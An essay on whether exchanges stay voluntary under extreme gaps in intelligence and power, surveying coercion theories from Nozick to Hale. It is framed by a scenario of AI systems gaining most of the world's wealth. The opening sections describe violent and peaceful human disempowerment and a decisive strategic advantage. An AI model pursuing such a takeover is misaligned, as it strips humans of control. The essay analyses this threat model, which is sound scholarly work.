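# Whether exchange can be voluntary under extreme differences in intelligence and power

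## What makes an exchange voluntary

A voluntary exchange is a trade that both sides choose to make without being forced. Courts, economists and political philosophers all give such trades a special standing. If two farmers agree to swap a cow for a plough, outsiders usually have little reason to undo the swap, and neither farmer can easily complain about the terms later. This works well enough when the two sides are roughly equal. It gets harder when one side has much more intelligence, information or power than the other, because the weaker side can sincerely agree without having had much influence over what happened.

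Artificial intelligence gives this old problem an extreme form. Suppose AI systems came to hold most of the world's wealth through a series of trades that humans agreed to. Would that be a conquest, or would the AI systems merely have outcompeted everyone?

Matthew Barnett expects AI systems whose goals differ from ours to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property, and he thinks humans may well gain from the trade (*Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Effective Altruism Forum). Peter Salib, a legal scholar, argues that giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue would make them less likely to attack humanity (*Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, AXRP podcast, 2025).

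Violent disempowerment means that AI systems take control by force or by breaking the law, against the wishes of human society. Peaceful disempowerment means that humans hand control over through legal and economic processes, for instance through economic outcompetition, in which AI systems gain most wealth and influence by lawful trade and production. (Whether a handover of that sort deserves the word "peaceful" is a dispute of its own.)

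In principle, either a buyer or an invader could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in power large enough to allow complete domination of the world. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also take much more than the ability to destroy, since the dominant party may need to be safe from attack itself. Because buying and invading could both lead to this position, determining whether a conquest took place requires looking at the trades and at why people agreed to them.

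### Nozick's chain of marriages

The least demanding definition of a voluntary choice comes from economics. If a person has at least one option besides the default and takes it, she has revealed that she prefers it, and an economist will say that the choice was voluntary and left her better off, where "better off" means only that she chose it. Liberty Matters' *Ideal Voluntariness* (2015) points out that, by this reasoning, a person who gives in to a demand in order to escape a beating also acts voluntarily, because she prefers giving in to being beaten. It concludes that such a choice is mere acquiescence, which can't make the result just. That seems right. If nearly every choice is voluntary, then calling a trade voluntary gives nobody a reason to respect it.

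Robert Nozick, a philosopher known for defending the free market, wanted a definition that would give such a reason. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that whether a choice is voluntary depends on what limits the person's options. If nature limits them, the choice is still voluntary, so someone who would rather fly unaided but can't still walks voluntarily. If other people limit them, their actions can make the choice non-voluntary only if they had no right to act as they did.

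Nozick illustrates this with twenty-six women, A to Z, and twenty-six men, A′ to Z′, who all want to marry. Everyone ranks the potential partners in the same order, from A and A′ down to Z and Z′. A and A′ choose each other. B would have preferred A′, and B′ would have preferred A, but those two are taken, so B and B′ marry. This continues down the alphabet until Z and Z′ can only marry each other or stay single, though each would have preferred any of the other twenty-five. Nozick holds that they still marry voluntarily, because the other fifty people wronged no one by making choices they had a right to make, even though those choices narrowed Z and Z′'s options.

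Nozick then applies the example to the labour market. Z is now a worker who must work or starve because other people's actions leave no third option. Nozick says Z chooses to work voluntarily if A through Y each acted voluntarily and within their rights. To check whether they did, one starts with A, who had the widest choice, and considers each person in turn.

On this account, whether Z's choice is voluntary depends on the history of the chain and on a theory of who had which rights. A single theft or fraud early in the chain could change the answer, but bad options alone couldn't, even if Z's only alternative is starvation. A human at the end of a long series of lawful purchases by AI systems would be in about the same position as Z.

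### Olsaretti's two cities

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti has been the most persistent critic of this definition. In *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998), she objects that it is moralised, meaning that one has to settle who had a right to do what before one can tell whether a choice was voluntary. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use voluntariness to determine which transfers of property are legitimate.

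On Olsaretti's own definition, a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. The standard of acceptability is objective, and Olsaretti suggests using well-being. An alternative that would leave a person without food, water or shelter is unacceptable. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, illustrates the problem with letting people judge for themselves what is acceptable, using the example of someone who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink. On a subjective standard, he would drink champagne at a party non-voluntarily and bear no responsibility for it, which is silly.

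Olsaretti distinguishes voluntariness from freedom with two cases. Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She wants to leave but stays because she knows she would die on the way. She is free to leave, since nobody prevents her, but she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by an impenetrable wire fence, so she is unfree to leave. But she is content there and has no wish to go. The lack of alternatives isn't her reason for staying, so she stays voluntarily.

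Nozick's test seems to give the opposite result for each city. Daisy stays voluntarily because the desert is a fact of nature. On a literal reading, Wendy stays non-voluntarily if whoever built the fence had no right to build it, however happy she is. Nozick's test depends on how the options came to be so few, whereas Olsaretti's depends on how bad they are and whether their badness moved the person. Olsaretti (2004), in *The free market, force and choice*, concludes that libertarians have looked only for coercion and missed other ways people's choices can be forced.

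### What the chooser believes

If a choice is non-voluntary because of the chooser's reason for making it, then her beliefs matter, even when they are wrong. Colburn illustrates this with two bank managers. A robber points a gun at Hilda and tells her to open the safe. She complies because she thinks the gun is loaded, but it is empty. Hilda had an acceptable alternative, since she could have safely refused, but she acted non-voluntarily because she opened the safe believing she had no such alternative. Later the same robber threatens Grace, who has heard Hilda's story and assumes the gun is empty again. She opens the safe anyway because she dislikes her employers. This time the gun is loaded, so Grace had no acceptable alternative, but she acted voluntarily because the lack of an alternative was not her reason for opening the safe.

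Olsaretti (2008) accepts this in a reply with the same title as Colburn's paper, *The Concept of Voluntariness*. Her definition now refers to the alternatives "which the chooser believes she faces" (quoted in Bornschein 2022, *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*). But she asks why some false beliefs should affect voluntariness and others should not. Hilda's mistake about the gun makes her choice non-voluntary, while the champagne drinker's mistake about what is acceptable does not have that effect.

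Olsaretti resists Colburn's other proposal, that an alternative is unacceptable in the relevant sense only if it would seriously harm the chooser or people whose well-being they treat as their own. She thinks the moral character of the options should count. Colburn is worried about moral choices, such as that of a strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a pond. Saving the baby is his only morally acceptable option, but it would be odd to say that he therefore does so non-voluntarily and deserves no praise. Colburn admits that the restriction has a drawback. Suppose Carlos takes a farm job with dangerous pesticides because otherwise he will starve. His choice is non-voluntary. But if he could also grow coca for the drug trade in decent conditions, and refused on moral grounds, he would count as taking the pesticide job voluntarily on Colburn's version.

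Her position seems more convincing where one party can influence the other's options. On Colburn's version, a stronger party could make a forced choice voluntary just by adding an alternative that no decent person would take.

Colburn makes a point about long-term choices in a footnote that also bears on the AI scenario, though he wasn't writing about AI. A heavy drinker who quits because drink will eventually kill him may still be doing so voluntarily, since one more drink is unlikely to kill him and Colburn judges a long-term choice by the decision the person makes now. By the same reasoning, if each seller in a long series of sales could have kept her land or shares without serious harm, each sale is voluntary, even if the series leaves everyone in a position that nobody would have accepted in one step. Olsaretti's definition is stricter than Nozick's about desperate trades, but it may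 be no stricter about gradual ones.

### Working or starving

Suppose a worker, Z, takes a dangerous, badly paid job only because he would otherwise starve, and everyone else has acted within their rights. Nozick counts Z's choice as voluntary and Olsaretti doesn't, even if they agree on all the facts of Z's life. Olsaretti would count it as voluntary if Z liked the work and would do it anyway.

Others have looked for a middle position. Aristotle called some acts mixed, and his example, which *Just Market Exchanges* applies to markets, is a captain who chooses to throw cargo overboard in a storm but wouldn't do so in good weather. In *Euvoluntariness and just market exchange*, Guzman and Munger (2013) call an exchange voluntary if nobody brings it about by threatening active aggression. They reserve "euvoluntary" (truly voluntary), a word from Munger's earlier work, for voluntary exchanges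 in which neither party trades out of dire necessity or has enough bargaining power to impose an abusive price. Z's job is then voluntary but not euvoluntary, and they argue that such an exchange can still be just. But they don't use "voluntary" quite consistently. In the abstract of the journal version, they describe a person driven to trade by thirst or hunger as coerced, and they say that coerced exchange can't be voluntary.

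A non-voluntary exchange isn't necessarily wrongful. Bornschein recounts a case by Gordon Barnes in which you are lost in a desert and a stranger who knows the way lets you follow him out. You have no acceptable alternative to following him, but he has done you no wrong. Olsaretti argues that injustice arises when someone intentionally and avoidably contributes to another person's being forced, as the stranger would if he agreed to guide you only in return for ten years of work at subsistence wages. Bornschein isn't sure, because he says you are forced by being lost, which the stranger didn't cause.

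He also worries that Olsaretti's definition could harm the people she wants to protect. If libertarians adopted it and refused to enforce contracts that someone made because they had no acceptable alternative, they would have to refuse to enforce most contracts of the very poor, including those the very poor make with each other. This would close off one of their few ways out of poverty. That is a fair objection to using voluntariness as the only test of an enforceable contract. It is a weaker objection to the definition itself, which could be a correct account of forced choice even if courts should sometimes enforce contracts that people were forced to make.

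### How fallbacks set the price

The desert guide can ask for ten years of labour because the traveller's other option is death. Economists describe such limits with reservation prices. A person's reservation price is the worst price at which they would still rather deal than not. If a buyer values a good at 100 and it costs the seller 20 to supply it, the buyer's reservation price is 100 and the seller's is 20. The surplus, or total gain from the deal, is 100 − 20 = 80, and the price determines how much of it each gets. If they split it evenly, the price is 60 and each gains 40.

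So far each side's fallback (what it is left with if there is no deal) is zero. In general, call the buyer's fallback *b* and the seller's *s*. The surplus is whatever the deal creates beyond what the two could get without it, which is 80 − *b* − *s*. With an even split, each side ends up with its fallback plus half of the surplus:

- buyer: *b* + (80 − *b* − *s*)/2
- seller: *s* + (80 − *b* − *s*)/2
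- price: 60 − (*b* − *s*)/2

If the buyer could get a substitute elsewhere that would leave her 30 better off, *b* is 30, the price falls to 45, and she is left with 55. If there is no substitute and going without the good would harm her by 40, *b* is −40, her reservation price rises to 140, the price rises to 80, and she is left with 20. She pays half a unit more for every unit her fallback gets worse.

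Notice what has happened to the surplus. It was 50 when the buyer had a substitute and it is 120 when she is desperate, although the good and its cost are the same as before. Her own gain from trade, measured from her fallback, has gone up from 25 to 60, and she is worse off. So the size of the gain that both sides make from a deal is a poor guide to how well the weaker party is doing. (What one should measure the gain from is the problem of baselines, which gets complicated once the stronger party can move them.)

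The even split assumes that both sides bargain equally well, which favors the weaker party. If the seller can take nine tenths of the surplus, the desperate buyer pays 128 and ends up at −28. She will still agree, since refusing would leave her at −40.

A bad price doesn't by itself make a choice forced, though. When the buyer's fallback drops from 30 to zero, she pays 15 more, but if a fallback of zero is still acceptable, she buys voluntarily in Olsaretti's sense. Colburn insists on judging each alternative on its own merits, so a very generous offer doesn't make refusal unacceptable merely because refusing would be foolish. An AI system that offered people far more for their land than it was worth to them wouldn't, by that alone, be forcing them to sell.

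### Reasoning, information and power

"Far smarter and more powerful" covers several advantages that can exist separately. A mechanic may know much more about cars than a more intelligent customer does, and a robber with a gun doesn't need to be knowledgeable or intelligent. Each advantage threatens a different condition of voluntary choice.

A party that controls enough resources or force can affect whether the other side has an acceptable alternative, which matters on Olsaretti's account. It may also be able to act beyond its rights without anyone stopping it. If it did, the resulting choices would be non-voluntary on Nozick's test as well.

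Unequal information can leave the chooser with false beliefs about her alternatives. Hilda opened the safe because she believed that an empty gun was loaded, and a better-informed party can leave a mistake like hers uncorrected. Colburn notes that people can also make the opposite mistake, thinking an option is acceptable when it isn't. He concludes that decent options aren't enough to secure voluntary choice, and that people must also be well informed about them.

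Unequal reasoning ability is harder to classify. It threatens deliberation, which matters to another sense of "voluntary" that Olsaretti takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In this sense, a voluntary act is intentional in the relevant respect and, so far as the agent deliberated, results from that deliberation. A person may have every document in front of her and still be unable to work out how the terms will affect her, so more documents won't help. She intends to sign, but it is much less clear that she intends the consequences of signing.

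Olsaretti ties this sense of "voluntary" to praise and blame, and her own to who should bear the costs of a choice. Colburn doubts that the two kinds of responsibility are so distinct. If they are, someone who has acceptable alternatives, knows she has them, and agrees to terms she can't understand has still chosen voluntarily in the sense that makes her bear the costs.

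## Threats and offers when the stronger party sets the baseline

The bargaining calculations above measured each side's gains from a fixed fallback. But a stronger party can sometimes change the weaker party's fallback before proposing anything. Its proposal may then look generous compared with the situation the stronger party created, and terrible compared with the one before. Philosophers call the situation used for comparison the baseline, and much of the modern literature on coercion is a debate about how to choose it.

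In this literature, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off than the baseline if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off than the baseline if they accept. Most theorists hold that threats, but not offers, can coerce. Coercion means getting someone to act by force or threat, though theorists disagree about whether it must also be wrongful.

### Nozick's conditions

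Nozick started the argument with an essay called "Coercion" (1969), five years before *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

- P aims to keep Q from choosing to do A;
- P tells Q something which indicates that, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it;
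- Q finds this credible;
- Q doesn't do A, and part of her reason is to make the consequence less likely.

In a bargain, a threat attaches a penalty to refusing the deal. For example, a robber tells a passer-by that he will shoot her if she refuses to hand over her wallet, and she hands it over because she believes him.

The conditions are detailed because it is easy to construct cases that resemble coercion but don't qualify. Kiener's encyclopedia entry, *Coercion*, points out that a robber doesn't coerce someone who, like Grace the bank manager, thinks the gun is harmless and complies for another reason. A course handout, *Coercion* (2026), describes several of Nozick's refinements. If someone shouts "One more step, and you are dead!", meaning that he will shoot, the hearer may take it as a warning about a loose rock overhead and stop out of caution. So Nozick adds that the person coerced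 must know she has been threatened. And if a listener says he will turn off his hearing aid if you say another word, you may stop talking, but Nozick doesn't think he has coerced you, because carrying on wouldn't have left you worse off.

Any offer can be reworded as a threat, as when a shopkeeper's offer to sell you bread is described as a threat to withhold it unless you pay. The Stanford entry points out that a robber and a drug company could both propose "your money or your life". A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it isn't. The robber's victim would normally keep both her money and her life, so his proposal is a threat. The patient would normally die without the drug, so the company's proposal is an offer.

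### The slave and the morning beating

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" can mean what we predict will happen or what we think people ought to do. Usually this makes no difference, since we neither predict that robbers will shoot people nor think they should. The two meanings differ in Nozick's slave case. An owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave has done. One day the owner says he won't beat him tomorrow if and only if the slave now does A.

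Suppose an owner who regularly beats his slave says he will skip the next beating if the slave does what he asks. Judged against what the slave can expect from past treatment, this is an offer, because he escapes the beating if he complies and gets the beating he would have got anyway if he refuses. Judged against how the owner morally ought to treat him, it is a threat, because the owner shouldn't beat him at all, or own him, and refusing leaves him worse off than if he weren't beaten. The two baselines differ because the owner's own behaviour produced the expectation. Anyone who mistreats another person regularly enough can make the mistreatment normal and then demand something in return for withholding it.

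Nozick takes as the baseline whichever of the two courses of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the moral baseline applies and the proposal is a threat.

In effect, the rule picks whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers, and this won't always be the moral one. In another of Nozick's cases, an addict's regular dealer says he will supply him only if the addict beats someone up. Morally, perhaps, nobody should be supplying the addict, but he prefers the usual sale, so that is his baseline and the dealer has threatened him. A dealer who had never supplied him and made the same proposal would be making an offer. The handout questions this. If a shop has sold bread for 10 lira all year and then raises the price, it has made its customers a worse offer, but surely it hasn't threatened them.

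Kiener records two objections to Nozick's treatment of baselines. Joel Feinberg criticised how Nozick understood the expected and moral baselines, and Daniel Lyons, in *Welcome Threats and Coercive Offers* (1975), criticised him for letting the recipient's preference decide between them. Relying on preference could give the wrong answer. If the slave came to believe he deserved his beatings and preferred to receive them, the owner's proposal would be an offer under Nozick's rule, even though the owner would have no more right to beat him than before.

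Michael Gorr instead proposed that preferences should settle every case, even when the two baselines agree. But most customers would prefer free electricity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Gorr would apparently have to say that a power company coerces them when it threatens to cut them off for not paying.

Nozick's two baselines, what would normally happen and what morality requires, are also less definite than they sound. Predictions of what would normally happen can be based on the last week or the last ten years, and people disagree about what morality requires. A party that can influence events over those ten years can partly determine what counts as normal.

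### A worker with nowhere else to go

Suppose a worker needs about 20 a week to feed and house herself, and can earn 60 from various employers. A stronger party wants her labour, so it spreads false stories about her until nobody else will give her regular work. She can still earn 10 from odd jobs. The stronger party then proposes to employ her for 30.

The proposal is a gain of 20 on her new baseline and a loss of 30 on her old one. Hillel Steiner devised a test that makes the ambiguity exact. Let *a* be the value to her of accepting, *b* the value of refusing and *n* the value of what would have happened without the proposal. Then:

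- the proposal is an offer if *a* > *b* = *n*
- the proposal is a threat if *n* > *a* > *b*

Here *a* is 30 and *b* is 10, so this is an offer if *n* is 10 and a threat if *n* is 60. Robert Stevens, in *Coercive Offers* (1988), rejects the test as a general definition because someone can make you an offer you would rather refuse. The worker's case doesn't raise that difficulty.

Taken literally, Steiner's *n* is 10, since he removes only the proposal and the lies were already circulating. Harry Frankfurt, according to a companion handout from the same course, asks what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened at all. If the lies count as intervention, *n* is 60. The verdict therefore depends on how much of the stronger party's past conduct one removes.

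By the time the worker hears the proposal, her expected baseline is 10. Her moral baseline is 60, because the stronger party shouldn't have lied about her. She prefers the moral baseline, so under Nozick's rule she faces a threat. Unlike the slave's beating, which is still to come, the damage to the worker's reputation has already happened. The moral baseline therefore stays at 60 only if the stronger party still owes it to her to repair that damage.

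Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) gives moral judgements a larger role. Wertheimer drew two requirements for coercion from his study of how American courts handle contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent. A proposal is coercive only if the proposer would respond to a refusal by making the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights. The proposal must also leave her no reasonable choice but to give in. Whether she has a reasonable choice depends on what the proposer demands. The threat of a beating might leave her no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but she could still reasonably refuse to commit a murder.

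Michael Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, shows why this view is attractive with a pair of cases based on Wertheimer's. A private pharmacist sells a patient urgently needed medicine for a fair price of $50. A publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the medicine free, demands a $50 kickback for it. Both patients need the medicine and pay $50, but only the second seems coerced. The obvious explanation is that only the second patient had a right to free medicine.

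The worker's case meets both of Wertheimer's requirements if the stronger party owes her a correction. She has a right not to be lied about, and she can't live on 10. The case would be less clear if the stronger party had instead burned down the other employers' factories. That would have wronged the owners, but the worker had no right to a job with them, so on a strict reading nobody would have violated her rights.

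David Zimmerman thinks that even an offer can coerce. In his example, an employer offers a destitute person on an island a wage barely sufficient to live on. The wage is better than nothing, but the employer has been preventing anyone from building boats, so she can't get to the mainland and a better job. Zimmerman compares the offer with what she would have if the employer weren't interfering, and on that baseline it coerces her. The same reasoning applies to the worker's case, with 60 as the baseline.

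One reply to Zimmerman is that the ban on boats coerces the islander, and the job offer only exploits the ban. That may well be the better description, but it makes little difference to whether she should have to keep the contract, since either way the employer got her signature by closing off her alternatives.

### Pressure, power and two kinds of coercion

Feinberg goes further than Zimmerman. In Feinberg's example, a lecherous millionaire offers to pay for the treatment that will save a poor woman's child if she has sex with him. The millionaire didn't make the child ill or the woman poor, and the child would die without his offer, so he has added an option. Feinberg still says the millionaire coerces her, because she has "no choice" except to comply or suffer something unacceptable. He judges coercion by how much pressure the proposal puts on her will, as she sees it.

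Feinberg's account fits many people's reaction to the millionaire, but it has odd results elsewhere. It would count an offer as coercive if the offer were tempting enough to put as much pressure on someone as a threat does, and it would count a threat to pat someone on the back as coercive if they were terrified of it. Refusing leaves the worker unable to feed herself, so Feinberg can say that the proposal coerces her regardless of who spread the stories.

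Scott Anderson thinks this line of work focuses on the wrong person. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008), he objects that Nozick's conditions deal at length with the victim's thinking but hardly at all with the coercer's power. He argues that a man with a real gun, a child with an obvious toy water pistol, and a bookseller who raises his prices could all meet the conditions Nozick sets for the coercer.

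Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, defends an older view of coercion as the use of a large difference in power to limit what another person can do. The standard cases are killing, injuring, shackling and imprisoning, which stop almost everything a person might want to do. Threats are effective because the person making them has the power to do such things. Anderson extends the idea to exile, social disgrace and denying people food, shelter or tools. An economic threat can also be coercive if one agent or a few colluding agents control something crucial such as land, water, banking or employment. Where many employers compete, a refusal to hire someone is usually just an inconvenience.

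Anderson also cares about how the weaker person became weak. Finding someone in a deep hole gives you a lot of control over them, but digging the hole and pushing them in is quite different. The employer made the worker weak by ruining her reputation, which shut her out of almost all regular work, and then used her exclusion to get her labour. Anderson can recognise this as coercion without first deciding what she had a right to.

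Garnett suggests that the two camps are partly talking about different things. When we ask whether A coerced B, we may want to know whether A wronged B, whether B is to blame for what she did, or whether she must keep to her agreement. He thinks a rights-based account like Wertheimer's is roughly correct for these questions. But we may instead want to know how B's life is going, and in particular whether she has to live according to someone else's will. Coercion in this sense is bad for a person, and it can happen even if nobody has violated her rights.

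On his account, B suffers this bad in doing *x* if three conditions hold. First, she believes that *x* is her only way to avoid something worse than a certain threshold. Second, A has acted to get her to do *x* by helping to make that belief true, or by planting it when it is false. Third, A's reasons aren't simply the ones that move her. If I give you a painkiller so that your pain will stop, and you take it for the same reason, my will isn't foreign to yours.

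Either kind of coercion can occur without the other. Suppose a man in extreme poverty sells his kidney for $1,000 to a buyer who had nothing to do with his poverty. Garnett assumes that the seller has no right to the buyer's money, so the buyer hasn't coerced him in the sense that concerns wrongs, but has still subjected the seller to his will. Garnett says the seller would have just as little choice at a million dollars, though it would be much harder to call him exploited. In the reverse case, a corrupt customs official threatens to seize a rich traveller's necktie unless he pays a $100 bribe. The traveller pays because a new tie costs $110. The official has wronged him, but he could easily have refused.

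The worker suffers both kinds. The stronger party wronged her by lying about her, and she now works for it because she would otherwise go hungry.

### If the alternatives disappear lawfully

If the stronger party instead tells no lies, and the other employers close because its products are better and cheaper, the worker faces exactly the same choice as before, between a fallback of 10 and a proposal of 30.

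| Account | Alternatives lost to lies | Alternatives lost to lawful competition |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Threat | Offer |
| Wertheimer | Coercive | Not coercive |
| Zimmerman | Coercive | Depends on what counts as preventing |
| Feinberg | Coercive | Coercive |
| Anderson | Coercive | Coercive if the stronger party controls nearly all work |
| Garnett, as a wrong | Coercive | Not coercive |
| Garnett, as a bad | Coercive | Coercive |

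Nozick's moral baseline falls to 10 along with the expected one, because nobody owed it to the worker to keep other employers in existence. Wertheimer's verdict changes for the same reason. The worker still has no reasonable alternative, but refusing no longer leaves her worse off than she ought to be. One could still argue that the employer wrongs her because it has a duty to pay more. Garnett, discussing a similar case of a worker facing starvation, doubts that this argument works in general, since an employer may be unable to pay more without going out of business, and it may owe its help first to people who are even worse off.

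Zimmerman wants an account of coercive offers that doesn't rely on moral judgements, which makes "preventing" hard to define. If it means only causing, then the stronger party prevented the worker from earning 60 and its offer is coercive, but so is the offer of any firm that drives out its rivals and hires their staff for less. If lawful competition doesn't count as preventing, he needs to say why not. The natural answer is that the firm had a right to compete, but that is a moral judgement, and it brings his account close to Wertheimer's.

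Anderson would still ask whether the stronger party's refusal to hire the worker now shuts her out of work altogether, because the lawfulness of the competition doesn't determine whether she is coerced. Joan McGregor, whom the Stanford entry discusses, holds that the stronger party coerces the weaker if the weaker party has nobody else to deal with and the stronger takes advantage of its influence over whether some great evil befalls her. On her view, this is coercion wherever the bargaining strength came from.

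A second employer would change B's position more than the law does. Garnett notes that if B has two acceptable job offers, she isn't subject to either employer's will, because she can always work for the other.

The worker's poverty also affects some of the verdicts. If every figure except the 20 she needs to live on were 100 higher, she would have earned 160 before, her fallback would now be 110, and the proposal would be 130. The proposal would still be a gain of 20 on one baseline and a loss of 30 on the other, so Steiner's test would give the same results. But she could live comfortably on 110. Wertheimer would no longer say that anyone had coerced her, even if the stronger party had brought this about by lying, because she would have a reasonable alternative. Garnett would treat her like the traveller with the necktie, as someone wronged by another person but not subjected to his will.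 A theory can distinguish the two cases only if it considers the size of the fallback as well as the direction in which it moved.

### A party that plans years ahead

Most of these theories grew out of cases that last a few minutes, such as a gunman threatening a passer-by. A far-sighted party could begin twenty years before the bargain, buying up employers when they are cheap and acquiring the land where new ones would have built, until the worker's town has only one source of regular jobs. It never threatens anyone, and when she is old enough to work, it offers her 30 when her fallback is 10.

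This isn't coercion on Nozick's account, because the stronger party has only told her that a job is available and has made no threat. She has never known a town with other employers, so she expects 10. The moral baseline may be higher if any of the party's purchases were unlawful, but someone would have to discover the violation and show that the party still owes her something two decades later.

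Wertheimer has the same difficulty, and a further one if he takes the recipient's rights from the law. A party with enough influence over legislation could change what she is entitled to, which would lower the moral baseline itself. (The lawyer and economist Robert Hale traced much ordinary bargaining power to legal rules about property.)

Zimmerman and Frankfurt do better in principle, since they can subtract the stronger party's interference whether or not it made a threat. But twenty years of interference is hard to subtract. Suppose the stronger party also invented machines that made the whole region richer. The worker would earn 25 if that party had never existed, and 60 if it had built the machines but left the other employers alone. Its offer of 30 is 5 more than the first baseline and 30 less than the second, and either could be described as what she would earn "without its interference".

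Anderson's account of coercion doesn't require a threat or a baseline, which helps here, but it does require knowing why a party accumulated power and how it uses that power. He allows that a large man and a small, unarmed woman can deal as equals in nearly all respects if the man gives her meaningful assurances that he won't use his strength against her. He also wouldn't say that a weakling coerces the local bully by building up his muscles until the bully leaves him alone. Buying a rival could be part of a plan to trap workers or a way to cut costs, and the purchase would look the same from outside.

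Feinberg can ignore this history and look at the pressure on the worker when she gets the offer. Garnett's account of coercion as a bad also works here, and it can include the preparation. If I warn you that a bridge is unsafe and you take another route, I haven't subjected you to my will. But if I secretly sabotaged the bridge beforehand to make you change your route, I have subjected you to my will without threatening you.

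But these accounts rely on a threshold, and a far-sighted party could keep the worker just above it. Suppose she needs 20, and the party leaves her with a fallback of 21 and offers her 25. Her fallback is acceptable, so Feinberg would find no unacceptable consequence, and Garnett would not say that she is subject to the party's will. Wertheimer would find neither a violated right nor a forced choice, and Olsaretti would call her acceptance voluntary. Anderson might still object if the party controlled enough of her other opportunities. Otherwise, the offer is coercive only on the purely causal version of Zimmerman's view, which also makes a great deal of ordinary business coercive.

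That may be the right result. People often lose good jobs to lawful competitors, and few of us would call it coercion. But on most of these accounts, a patient enough planner could take the worker from 60 to 25 without coercing her. Any complaint she has would have to be about something else, such as the unfairness of the terms or the unchecked power the planner now has over her.

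## Property rights as a source of coercive power

On several of these accounts, a firm that lawfully drives out its rivals is not coercive, because it had a right to compete. It also had rights to its factory, land and money, and those rights let it set the worker's wage.

Robert Hale, who taught law and economics at Columbia University, reviewed a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). Carver wanted a government that would stop private people from compelling each other, prevent destruction and deception, enforce contracts, and do a few other jobs. Hale replied that such a government would itself compel people a great deal, and would help property owners compel them further.

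### The worker who owns nothing

Property is a right to exclude others, and the state enforces it. The law forbids non-owners to use an owner's things even peacefully, for instance by sleeping in an empty factory. Carver was therefore wrong to think that a government protecting property merely stops people from using force against owners.

An owner can lift this prohibition for anyone he likes, so he can charge for lifting it. The charge may be trivial, such as five cents for a bag of peanuts. For someone who owns nothing, it is much larger. Hale goes through the ways such a person might avoid taking a job:

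- He must eat, but all the food belongs to someone, and the owners are unlikely to give him any without money.
- He could grow food, but in a settled country all the land belongs to someone too.
- He could make things to sell, but he can't make enough to live on without machinery, and its owners usually keep whatever it produces.

A worker who owns no property can refuse any particular employer, but he has to work for one of them to eat. Hale concludes that the law of property coerces him into working for a factory owner, although no law requires him to work.

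Hunger gives a person without money a reason to work, but so does property law, because it forbids him to take a loaf off a shelf. He might well be worse off if everyone could do that, since few people would bother to bake. This is an argument that the law is a good one, but it doesn't show that the law doesn't coerce him.

### Coercion on both sides

On Hale's account, workers and customers can coerce owners too, by withholding their labour or their cash. Hale points out that a factory owner would have to feed his workers in any case, just as he feeds his horses, because they work badly otherwise. If he pays them more than that, it is out of generosity, a sense of duty, or fear that they will leave. In the last case he is giving in to a threat, so high wages are also a product of coercion.

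Hale insists that calling an act coercive doesn't condemn it, which is an odd way to use the word. He considered reserving it for wrongful pressure but decided against it. Suppose a driver tells a pedestrian that he will take care not to hit him only if the pedestrian pays a thousand dollars. Most people would call this a threat because the driver has a duty to take care, even though he is only proposing not to do something. But if coercion means threatening to break a legal duty, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, no matter what it lets owners do. If it means threatening to break a moral duty, we have to decide that the pressure is wrong before we can call it coercive, so we can't then say it is wrong because it is coercive. Olsaretti found much the same circularity in Nozick's rights-based definition of voluntary choice.

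Samuels (1973), in *The Economy as a System of Power and Its Legal Bases*, drew on Hale's private papers and found that Hale was never happy with the word "coercion". He tried "compulsion", "pressure" and "influence" instead, but eventually preferred to keep "coercion" neutral and to write "unjustifiable coercion" for coercion that one has other grounds to condemn.

Samuels explains the theory by distinguishing two kinds of freedom. People have voluntary freedom if nobody else limits their options, and volitional freedom if they choose among options that others have limited. This sense of "voluntary" is far more demanding than Nozick's or Olsaretti's. Until Friday arrives, Robinson Crusoe has voluntary freedom, limited only by nature. After that, both men have only volitional freedom, because each limits what the other can do.

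Everyone in an economy is in this position, so Samuels asks who can coerce whom, and how much, rather than whether an economy contains coercion. He gives the example of university funding. If donors give their money to universities, students compete for places, and if they give it to students as scholarships, universities compete for students. Each side can withhold something from the other under both arrangements, but the side that receives the money has the advantage.

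### What happens when the rights move

The most contentious part of Hale's argument is that the government helps to exercise just as much constraint after a legal reform that transfers control of a factory from its owner to public officials or a body elected by the workers. Different people now exercise that constraint, but somebody still decides who may use the machines, and the police still remove anyone who uses them without permission.

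Hale thought a change in who controls factories might leave people more able to do what they want, just as traffic police constrain drivers but make it easier for people to move around. Whether it would is a question about the facts, and Hale objected that Carver had settled it by calling socialist programmes coercive and his own voluntary. Carver hoped to raise the wages of unskilled workers by making their labour scarcer, for example by restricting immigration. Like the socialist programmes, this would change how much harm each side can do by withholding what it has.

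Hale (1943), in *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty*, extended the argument to ordinary contracts. Each party to a bargain gives in to the other's threat to withhold something, so a court can't identify duress by compulsion alone. When the threat is to exercise an ordinary right, he thought, courts actually judge whether the terms are reasonable, usually by comparing them with the normal market price. But a market price can't prove that the two sides had fair bargaining power, because it depends on who owns what. Different rules about inheritance or government grants would have produced different wages and rents, which would also have been market prices.

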